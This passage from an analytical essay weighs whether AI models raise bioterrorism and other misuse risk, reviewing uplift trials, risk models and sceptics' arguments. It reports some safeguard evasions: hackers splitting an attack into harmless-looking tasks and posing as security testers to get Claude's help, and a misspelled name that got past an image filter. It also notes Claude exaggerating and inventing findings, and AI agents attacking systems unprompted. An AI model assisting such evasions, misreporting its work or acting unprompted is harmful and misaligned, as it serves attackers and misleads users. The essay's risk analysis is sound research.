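4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Do open models let fraudsters do more harm than they could with the alternatives, given those defences?
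5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. Companies could improve their filters, perhaps using the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, including any about how fast models will improve.

Some disagreements seem puzzling until one sees that someone has skipped steps. One researcher shows that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens and finds this alarming. Another is not alarmed, because the same information is on the internet. They agree about what the model can do, but only the second has considered what it adds to the information already available.

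Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They said this did not make those studies wrong, but that they were not enough on their own to show increased risk. They also worked through two cases. For sexual images altered without the subject's consent, they found considerable marginal risk. People could tune open models to depict a particular person and run them on an ordinary laptop, and there were already victims.

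In February 2024, "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the new ones too. That rating assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Anyone citing it about today's models first has to redo the fourth step, the assessment of marginal risk.

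The framework has other limits, some of which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It does not weigh a model's risks against its benefits, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. Its results also depend heavily on the choice of baseline. If analysts compare each new model only with the one before, every release may appear to add very little risk while the total keeps growing. Comparing every model with a world before chatbots avoids this problem, but it is less useful for judging what a developer would achieve by holding back one more release.

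Kapoor and colleagues set aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios" in a footnote and devoted their whole risk analysis to misuse. Replacing claims about minds with claims about attackers can therefore bring people into a discussion they would otherwise have avoided, but it did not convince Kapoor and colleagues that the danger was large. They found the evidence on bioweapons insufficient and noted that access to information might not be a major barrier to an attack anyway.

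### From a test result to a death toll

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report by Righetti (2025) for the research organisation GovAI, gives numerical estimates for several of the five premises. Righetti assumes the third, that a model supplies the missing knowledge, and asks what would follow if nobody added new safeguards. He starts from the problem that AI companies test whether their models help with dangerous biology but can't tell from the scores how many people might die.

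Righetti considers only attackers who work alone or in groups of up to five, and only viral epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people. He multiplies six quantities: the number of people with enough money and education, the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory, the share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

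He then imagines that an AI system has passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, access to the system raises the share of science and technology graduates who can make a virus within three months by 10 percentage points. In the second, judges rate the attack plans it helps people write at 7 out of 9, compared with 3.5 for teams with only the internet in a 2023 study. The table gives his central estimates before and after these results.

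| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and technology graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Whoever makes the release, he puts the chance that it starts an epidemic at about 20% and the average toll at 2.5 million, a figure he takes from the history of natural pandemics. He ran 100,000 simulations, drawing each quantity at random from a range, so multiplying the central values does not give exactly his results.

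In those results, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The risk grows sevenfold while the number of capable people grows elevenfold, because most of the newly capable belong to groups he thinks are much less likely than biology PhDs to attempt an attack. Using a standard American value for a human life, he prices the extra deaths at about $100 billion a year.

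The trial supplies only one of these numbers, the rise from 1% to 11% among graduates. Righetti used his own judgment in doubling the success rate for PhDs and in assuming that people would be more willing to try, since people attempt things more often when they expect to succeed. He left the rate for practical obstacles unchanged because he assumed that two effects would roughly cancel: the AI would help with planning, but the people who reached this stage with its help would be less able than those who reached it unaided.

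Patience matters as much as skill. Righetti estimates that, of people who put at least a month into such a project, 32% would last three months and only 8% a year. Yet people who kept at it for a year or more accounted for 63% of the successes that experts predicted for unaided graduates. An AI that helped only patient people would therefore add little risk. To change the risk much, it would have to get impatient novices to succeed within three to six months, which is a demanding standard.

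The premises also interact, so a critic can't show that two changes are tolerable together by showing that each is tolerable alone. If only the laboratory success rate for graduates rises, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only their willingness to try rises, to one per million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000.

### Where the experts part ways

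Righetti's interviewees disagreed most about laboratory success. Some thought even a biology PhD would struggle to make a virus outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could do it with online courses. In a related survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, answers to this question differed by several orders of magnitude. Respondents also split into two camps over whether any known virus design would spread well enough to cause an epidemic.

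Intention was nearly as contentious. Most terrorists want publicity for a cause, have allies they would rather not infect, and prefer methods that have worked before. But loners have fewer allies to worry about, and some doomsday cults would welcome the result. Righetti's comparisons with past weapons plots and attempts to assassinate American presidents suggested between 0.01 and 0.1 bioterrorism attempts per million people a year. Some survey respondents gave answers as high as 100 per million, but he suspected they had misread the question.

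Six experts and five superforecasters then reviewed the model. Their median estimates were close to his, with the annual chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. But they had read his reasoning before giving their own figures, which may have anchored them. The median expert also expected a much smaller increase in deaths than he did, from 5,000 to 7,000 a year. The reviewers' estimates varied more at each stage, with ranges covering about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for deaths.

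The model is still useful because it splits the dispute over whether AI bioterrorism is "realistic" into several narrower ones. A doubter can say which number is wrong and see how much the error changes the result. A doubter can do the same with Carlsmith's premises about takeover, but has far fewer past cases to consult.

### Premises that fail and expire

Claims about misuse can be tested, which helps when persuading sceptics, because a convincing trial could sway someone whose doubts about AGI have never shifted. But an unfavourable result can also discredit the argument. Someone who persuades a minister that chatbots can already enable novices to make bioweapons will struggle to defend that claim if the next trial finds that they cannot.

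Some premises are harder to test than others. Researchers can test whether volunteers can do laboratory work, but no experiment will show how many people want to start a pandemic. Righetti thinks this quantity will be harder for future research to estimate than the others, though governments may hold private data that would help. The January *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that officials keep key evidence about malicious actors and the obstacles they face confidential to prevent misuse. So a minister with security clearance may have good reasons to accept a premise that an academic may reasonably doubt until somebody publishes the evidence.

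Answers also go out of date, so a sceptic who called the third premise false in 2023 may have been right then and wrong two years later. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that 46 experts predicted that AI would not match top virology teams at troubleshooting until after 2030. Later testing found that it already had. These forecasts come from the same survey that Righetti used for his laboratory success rates, which is a reason to treat those rates with caution.

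Improved defences can also weaken the argument for doing more, because the fifth premise becomes false if a law or safeguard works well enough. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists several safeguards that developers have tried, including leaving sensitive data out of training, making a model unlearn hazardous material, and screening users' requests. Righetti's figures all describe a world without such measures, and he thinks some existing ones could reduce the risk substantially. Open models are harder to safeguard because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, and users can train the safeguards away.

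### Does the helper need general intelligence?

The weakest substitution in the first table is skill in one field for general capability. Transformer predicts that the first society-wide harms will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. This is easiest to imagine when an attacker needs only facts, but facts are also the easiest thing to get from other sources, so the system adds little risk.

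A model's help could be worth much more to a novice who needs to work out why his experiment failed, and the model would also look less narrow. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that no protocol transfers unchanged from one laboratory to another, because the water, equipment, reagents and people differ. A model coaching a novice would have to diagnose an unfamiliar problem from a poor description by someone who doesn't know what to look for. That seems to require the flexible reasoning about new situations that many AGI sceptics say present models lack.

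Progress so far is consistent with this suspicion but does not prove it. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, general-purpose language models improved substantially between May 2024 and January 2025 in tests of both biological weapons expertise and general scientific reasoning. One ability may depend on the other, or better training may have raised both.

None of this makes AGI a requirement, since a system could reason well about failed experiments and still be very bad at running a company. But it is safer to claim that AGI isn't needed than to claim that general reasoning isn't needed.

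How general an AI must be for the argument to work depends on whom it helps. Models trained only on proteins or genomes are clearly narrow, but an expert can supply the judgment they lack. By Righetti's figures, only about 150,000 people have suitable biology PhDs, and a fifth of them could already make a known virus, so the main danger is that a specialist tool helps them make something worse. Tens of millions of graduates account for most of the increase in capable attackers in his figures, and they would need a model that can teach patiently and adapt to them. Someone who thinks language models only imitate reasoning can accept the risk from experts and still doubt that such a model exists.

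## Trials that test whether AI helps attackers

In an uplift trial, researchers give one group of volunteers the internet and another group the internet plus an AI model, set both the same task, and compare the results. The difference is an estimate of marginal risk, though only for those volunteers, that model and that task. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they have to choose a substitute, such as a written plan, a set of test questions or permitted laboratory work. Many disagreements about the results stem from disagreement over how good the substitute is.

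### Written plans

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 15 small groups play the attackers. Some groups had only the internet, while others also had a language model from the summer of 2023. Each group planned a biological attack, and experts rated how viable the plan was. According to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale. If the models made no difference, about 64% of such trials would still show a gap at least that large by chance. With so few groups, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The highest score went to a team that specialised in getting round the models' safeguards, which may be a warning sign or may only reflect that team's ability.

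OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial from the same winter. Half of the 100 participants were biologists with doctorates and half were students, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons*. They worked on tasks about creating a biological threat, some with only the internet and others with GPT-4 as well, and OpenAI compared the accuracy of their answers. It found "at most a mild uplift", which was too small to be conclusive. A trial that compares many outcomes will usually show a few differences by chance, and Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) note in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that OpenAI's differences were not statistically significant after the standard correction for this.

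In May 2025, Anthropic reported quite different results from a planning trial in the system card for its Claude 4 models (a document about their abilities and risks). Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, and consultants from Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The group with only the internet averaged 25%. Groups that also had Claude with its safeguards removed averaged 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 (1.70 times the internet-only score) and 63% with the stronger Claude Opus 4 (2.53 times). Every participant still made critical errors.

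Anthropic had judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. These thresholds are hard to take literally. If the control group averages 25%, even perfect plans score only four times as high, so no model could reach 5. The ratio also depends heavily on the scores of the few people in the control group, who had no model. If they had averaged 20%, the same Opus 4 plans would have scored 3.15 times as high, over the acceptable limit instead of under it.

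### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain, make or use CBRN weapons. Opus 4's ratio was below the acceptable limit, but the company thought it was too close to the limit to rule out the danger. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company adopted the safeguards as a precaution, without having determined whether Opus 4 needed them. The safeguards included programs that screen conversations for a narrow class of dangerous biological information, and tighter protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic said it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

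Besides the planning trial, expert testers thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, and it did better than earlier models on long virology tasks. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan described Opus 4's performance in the trials as "significantly greater" than that of Google search or earlier models. Three weeks later, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) questioned whether tests like these measured the danger of amateurs developing bioweapons.

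Anthropic added safeguards because it could no longer rule out that a model supplies the knowledge an attacker lacks, though it did not claim to have shown this. Under such a rule, an ambiguous trial is a reason for more safeguards, and a company can act on the misuse argument before the argument's central empirical premise is settled.

### Work in a laboratory

These trials don't test Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection about tacit knowledge, because writing a plan takes no laboratory skill. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small pilot that the company had already run on this in 2024. Eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude gave no visible uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, and Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle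 than many had suggested. That would be slightly worrying whether or not AI helps, but eight people doing simple procedures can't settle either point. Gupta and colleagues list another pilot whose results leaned towards the AI group, but its ten participants were also far too few.

Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports a trial that the Forum and Sentinel Bio funded. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.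 Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues had chosen completion of the three core tasks as their main outcome in advance. Five people in the internet group and four in the group with models completed all three.

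| Success on the three core tasks | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters greatly underestimated how hard novices would find the work, and they wrongly expected the models to double the success rate. The earlier expert forecasts about virology troubleshooting had instead underestimated AI.

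Nine successes are too few to say much about the main outcome. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculated that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, assumed a rise of 10 percentage points among graduates in his bioterrorism model. At the top of the interval, a success rate of 6.6% would rise to about 17%, so the trial does not quite rule out an increase of that size, though its tasks differed from the one in his model.

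The group with models tended to do better on the other measures. In cell culture, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session, and the group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps. On 21 of those steps, more people in the group with models completed the step than in the internet group.

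The researchers then pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Pooling is a sensible way to use sparse data, but they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. Because the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, the estimate is weaker evidence for a modest uplift than against a very large one.

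Volunteers in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with models came to think less of them, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped. On one task the models often gave wrong answers, and people who used them more did no better at cell culture. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that novices cannot tell good advice from bad. But 55% of the internet group mastered cell culture, which counts against her because the organisers had expected that task to depend on tacit knowledge.

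A real attacker would face problems that these volunteers did not. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks and a better model.

### Tasks on a computer

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported much larger effects for work that people can do on a computer. In the study, 57 novices attempted eight sets of biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. The paper describes those with AI models as "4.16× more accurate" than those with only the internet, but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

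On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with models beat the experts, who had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models working alone often did better still, which suggests that many novices used them badly. About 90% of the novices gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues draw a harsh conclusion about safeguards from this, but failing to mention trouble is weaker evidence than reporting none.

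The models made no clear difference on one set, a long virology design task, where the internet group averaged 0.58 and the group with models 0.53. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage, since nobody had to find it. If they are right, some of the uplift on the other tasks may have come from the models helping participants find the right source. The explanation is uncertain because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task.

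Both trials used models from mid-2025, so the models are unlikely to explain why the results differed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* infers from the two trials that AI may provide substantially more uplift for digital analysis than for laboratory work. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology could gain more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. In Hong's trial, prior experience made no clear difference to the models' effect, but very few participants had much experience.

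### Trials published since

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon when they did the work, ran the largest planning trial so far. The 527 participants, who had little or no training in the relevant science, wrote attack plans in all four CBRN domains. Some used an unreleased AI model from the start, some had only public tools, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with its help. Experts rated the plans without knowing how the participants had produced them. Uplift counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the rating scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

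Only the radiological plans met this standard. Biological plans, the main worry in the earlier trials, gave the least cause for concern. Yet experts rated the model's help as at least as good as an expert's in 19% of the biological cases they sampled and 69% of the chemical ones. A model can apparently give expert-level help and still add little to what a search engine provides, and analysts using the marginal-risk framework are meant to distinguish the two. Amazon retrained the model to remove the radiological uplift, and in a second test it no longer crossed the thresholds.

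Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adds a small planning trial comparing a 2026 model with Kimi K3, another open model. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial had no laboratory component. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

### Comparing the results

The numbers from these trials are all called "uplift", but they measure different things. Anthropic's 2.53 is a ratio of scores for a plan, Zhang's 4.16 is a ratio of the odds of a correct answer, and Hong's 1.4 is a ratio of the chances of finishing a laboratory task. None of them measures how much more likely an attack becomes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main term because the phrase doesn't specify the design, the quantity estimated, or the direction of the effect.

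Developers ran several of the trials on their own products. They have a reason to find those products safe, and perhaps also a reason to make them sound powerful. They also control access to the versions without safeguards, which outsiders need to test the worst case. Blind marking, as in the Amazon trial, prevents one kind of bias, but the developer still decides what to test and what to publish.

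With any trial design, the models tested age before the results are published. The models in RAND's study and Hong's trial were several months old when the results came out. Laboratory trials give the most realistic evidence but take longer to run than planning trials, so their results will usually be about models that attackers have already stopped using.

### Cyberattacks and observed use

With cyberattacks, researchers can study what real attackers do. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that in September it had detected a spying campaign, which it attributed with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers used Claude against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, and Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The hackers got round Claude's safeguards by splitting the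 attack into harmless-looking tasks and claiming to be doing defensive security tests.

In this case, people with real hostile intent chose to use a model, and at least some of their attacks succeeded. This supports premises that no trial with volunteers can test. The campaign was clearly misuse because people directed it, unlike the 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked systems that nobody had told them to attack.

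The campaign had no control group, however. A state-sponsored group could probably have broken into some of these organisations without AI, so the case is better evidence that AI saves skilled hackers labour than that it gives anyone a new ability. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the hackers had to check its work. Nearly everything the public knows about the campaign comes from Anthropic, whose product the hackers used, and some outside security specialists complained that the company had published too little technical detail for them to verify its account. Success in hacking is also weak evidence about biology, where an attacker has to do physical work that software cannot do.

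### Did null results change anyone's mind?

The early null results got some attention from people who had been worried. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people take AI risk seriously, publicised the RAND trial. The writer had previously passed on claims about AI and bioweapons, and thought the negative result should be better known. The writer was correcting the record more than changing their mind, and also pointed out a weakness in RAND's method.

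RAND went beyond its data when it wrote in its abstract that existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of a biological attack, because Mouton and colleagues had measured only the quality of plans from 15 groups. In March 2024, Walsh argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the RAND and OpenAI findings "should not be considered conclusive" and were more useful as a guide to better research. The null results gave critics such as Kapoor and colleagues, who already found the evidence on bioweapons insufficient, no reason to change their minds, and people who feared misuse could reasonably answer that small trials miss real effects.

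Anthropic gave another answer in September 2025. It acknowledged that RAND had found no significant difference, but said that models had become substantially better since 2023 and that its own trial, with a similar design, now showed clearer warning signs. This seems fair up to a point. Evidence that a model is dangerous usually applies to its successors too, unless the developer deliberately removes the ability, as Amazon did. Because models tend to improve, evidence that one is harmless may not apply to later ones. But if every null result can be dismissed as out of date, no trial could count against the misuse argument. To avoid this, its proponents would have to say in advance what result from a current model would reassure them.

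Some of them did state a standard, at least for developers. Zhang and colleagues wrote that governments and AI companies must either show that their models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or adopt much stronger safeguards. This puts the burden of proof on the companies and is close to the rule Anthropic had already followed. In 2024, Anthropic's pilot with eight people found no uplift in the laboratory, but the company still strengthened its safeguards the next year.

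The larger laboratory trial also seems to have changed few minds. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, notes that Hong's trial found no significant uplift, but adds that so many participants failed in both groups that an effect would have been hard to detect. It concludes that AI could still provide some uplift. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result to estimate the worst case, and called for policy that adapts as new trials come in. A sceptic can just as fairly cite the trial as evidence that high scores on biology tests exaggerate what novices can do.

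There is even less evidence that the trials swayed officials. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, released a year and a half after the RAND and OpenAI trials, still called for national-security testing of models and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The null results evidently did not stop the government from acting, but the dates alone cannot show whether officials had considered the results and found them weak, or had never relied on trials.

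## What researchers who doubt AGI have written and signed

Several well-known AGI sceptics had written about misuse before the first large laboratory trial. Some of them seem to endorse the misuse argument, but it is easy to read too much into this, because people can agree with it in four ways:

- They may accept a premise, such as that an AI model could help someone who wants to do harm.
- They may accept the risk, meaning that this help makes serious harm noticeably more likely.
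- They may give that risk priority over others.
- They may support a remedy, such as restricting models or checking orders for DNA.

People often agree in one of these ways but not the others. A bank's head of security might think chatbots help fraudsters write better emails but expect her filters to catch them. A biologist who has feared smallpox terrorism for thirty years might support checks on DNA orders without having an opinion about chatbots.

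### Mediocre AI with too much access

In March 2023 Hinton said publicly that he was worried about AI. Marcus shared the warning, and some of his readers wondered whether he had changed his mind about AGI. He answered in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023) that he hadn't. He still agreed with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that language models were an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI.

Marcus argued that power matters more than intelligence, and that power often depends on access. A fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. Similarly, an unreliable language model could do serious harm if huge numbers of people used it and companies connected it to other software, as a firm called Adept had just raised $350 million to do. He called this the risk from "Mediocre AI".

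That label covers malfunction as well as misuse. On misuse, Marcus drew on a new report from Europol, the EU's police agency, which warned that language models could help criminals write convincing phishing messages and help terrorists gather information. He went much further than Europol, suggesting that terrorism aided by language models might lead to nuclear war or to the deliberate spread of a pathogen worse than covid-19. He didn't explain how this would happen, and the passages he quoted from Europol don't support it, since the terrorist activities they mention are raising money and sharing files anonymously. He said he had "no earthly idea" how likely such disasters were, but thought the chance was above zero.

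Marcus therefore accepted both the premise and the risk but refused to rank the risk. When Dan Brickley, a Google researcher, asked him to, he replied that sepsis kills fewer people than cancer and we should still work on sepsis. He proposed no remedy for misuse and asked what, "if anything", people could do to stop criminals and terrorists. He had just signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but that proposal concerned AI development in general.

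His essay is poor evidence that misuse arguments persuade people who reject takeover scenarios. He had often warned about misinformation, so nobody had to convince him that people might misuse language models. He also took loss of control seriously. He agreed with Hinton that it was reasonable to worry about self-improving machines, and he described current models as a "dress rehearsal" for technology that might be even harder to control. But he doubted that such machines were close, or that language models would lead to them.

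### Misuse without weapons

Narayanan and Kapoor are more dismissive of AI takeover. In December 2024 they published a WIRED essay titled *Worry About Misuse of AI, Not Superintelligence*. They agreed that researchers should study advanced AI as a long-term worry. But they predicted that the risks of 2025 would come from what people did with AI rather than from AI acting on its own, and they called fears of the latter "sci-fi worries".

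The title sounds like a clear endorsement of the misuse argument, but the essay does not mention biological weapons, or weapons of any kind. These are its main examples:

- Lawyers filed court documents citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Two in New York had to pay a $5,000 fine.
- Sexually explicit fake images of Taylor Swift spread online. People had made them with a Microsoft tool that was supposed to refuse requests for images of real people, but misspelling her name was enough to get round this.
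- Public figures dismissed real recordings as fakes. Tesla argued that a 2016 video of Elon Musk might be one.
- A company sold software that claimed to judge job applicants from video interviews. A study found that wearing glasses or sitting in front of a bookshelf could fool it.
- The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The prime minister and his cabinet resigned.

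Of these, only the Swift images fit the misuse uplift argument. The lawyers were careless rather than malicious. The Dutch officials presumably wanted to catch fraudsters, but their software did the job badly. Someone who calls a real video fake doesn't need to use AI, because the public already knows that convincing fakes exist.

A reader could agree with the whole essay and still think AI-assisted bioterrorism is a fantasy. Its main prediction was only about 2025, so it did not cover the unprompted attacks by AI agents in 2026.

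Other critics of takeover scenarios have used "misuse", or something close to it, for harms that have little to do with terrorists. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that the greatest risks have historically come from the people who control a technology. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* lists mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse among the more pressing problems. In these accounts, many of the people to fear already hold power in governments, armies and large companies. If they are the main danger, restricting the best models to a few companies makes little sense, although it might be a good way to keep the models from terrorists.

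### Where the defences should go

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing but think the economic effects will take decades, and they find the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. This time they use "misuse" only when the user has bad intentions, so most of the examples from WIRED would no longer count.

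*AI as Normal Technology* accepts that the "risk of bioweapons is real" and that bioterrorists will probably find some use for language models, as people in most fields do. But it denies that this makes bioterrorism an AI risk any more than an internet risk, since information about bioweapons is already online. It adds that defences such as restricting access to dangerous materials will work whether or not the attacker used AI.

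The comparison with the internet assumes that a chatbot adds little to what is already online, which uplift trials are designed to test. The argument about defences is more convincing, because even if AI made ten times as many people capable of an attack, all of them would still need materials. But with more attackers, one would be more likely to get past an imperfect check, so existing defences might have to become much stronger.

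*AI as Normal Technology* gives systemic risks such as inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press much higher priority than catastrophic ones. It ranks catastrophic misalignment, the risk behind the takeover argument, as by far the most speculative. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if we don't know whether it is zero and further research could tell us. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers once gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its course was already set, and more measurements settled whether it would hit. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no amount of observation now would reveal whether it will happen.

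This definition seems to cover part of the misuse argument too. Research could show whether a particular chatbot helps novices make a virus, and the answer might be that it doesn't. Bioterrorism would still be a real risk, but AI's contribution to it would be speculative.

Narayanan and Kapoor differ most from other people who worry about misuse on how to prevent it. *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) argues that defences against misuse must lie mainly outside the model, because a model often can't tell what its work is for. They say that no step in a phishing attack is inherently malicious. That is hard to believe about using stolen passwords, but a model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud. They would rather counter phishing by improving email filters, browsers and staff training. For biology, they recommend checks when people buy materials,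 including screening of orders.

This argument works better for some requests than for others. A request for help with a failed cell culture may reveal as little about the user's purpose as a request for help with an email. Asking how to make a deadly virus spread more easily is much more suspicious. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) therefore argue for targeted restrictions on certain capabilities, which might include limits on who can use some models.

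*AI as Normal Technology* concedes that training models to refuse requests can hinder "casual threat actors". This may be more important than it looks, because in Righetti's model of bioterrorism, AI adds much risk only if it helps impatient novices succeed. They are the attackers most likely to give up when a chatbot refuses.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that restrictions can make society less safe. They oppose *nonproliferation*, policies that limit how many people can get powerful AI. If most software relied on a few companies' models, a flaw in one model would affect software everywhere, as when computer worms spread through Windows machines in the 2000s. Outsiders would also find it harder to do safety research. Their argument seems right about a ban on open models, but less so about narrower measures. They also count removing dangerous abilities from a model as nonproliferation, and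 it is hard to see how Amazon made the market more concentrated by removing its own model's ability to help with radiological weapons.

They also object on political grounds, because they think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, many scholars opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of large AI models, because its justification convinced only people who already shared its unstated premises. They say officials should prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They see relying on fewer contested premises as a requirement of fair policy, as well as a way to win more votes.

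### Critics, and a partial shift in 2026

Some critics of *AI as Normal Technology* expect superintelligence soon. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of that paper's claims, including that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible, and that people can stay safe by controlling AI without aligning it. It also rejects labeling some risks speculative and then giving them low priority. The two sides disagree mainly about AI takeover, and someone on either side could still want to screen DNA orders.

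A writer who publishes as oliviahelens calls Narayanan and Kapoor's view "deeply wrong" in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), but thinks their policy conclusions may be correct, for nearly the opposite reason. She argues that because AI is not normal, the West can't risk slowing down its defences while its adversaries improve their means of attack.

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI would change the economy slowly, but not that it was safe to treat it as a normal technology. He pointed to cyberattacks and biological threats. Narayanan and Kapoor quote him as saying that treating AI as abnormal "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" that keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous. His position is roughly what one would expect if misuse arguments persuade people who resist grander claims, although doubting a sudden upheaval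 in jobs is not the same as doubting AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also published by the Knight Institute. They agreed that AI poses misuse risks and that its slow spread through the economy does not protect against them, because attackers, unlike companies, don't have to reorganise their work before they benefit from AI. The danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

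They still opposed extraordinary intervention, by which they meant measures that restrict activity before anyone has shown that it does harm, restrict people other than the wrongdoers, or bypass normal lawmaking. One of their examples of overreach is a bill introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have made it a crime to put bomb-making instructions on the internet, but the final law covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime. Another example is the American government's attempt, later largely abandoned, to restrict encryption, which now protects online banking.

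Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that controls on nuclear weapons work partly because bombs need enriched uranium, and that AI has no such bottleneck. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting models gains a few months at most. That time could still be valuable if defenders use it well, and Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They call voluntary testing before release a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare.

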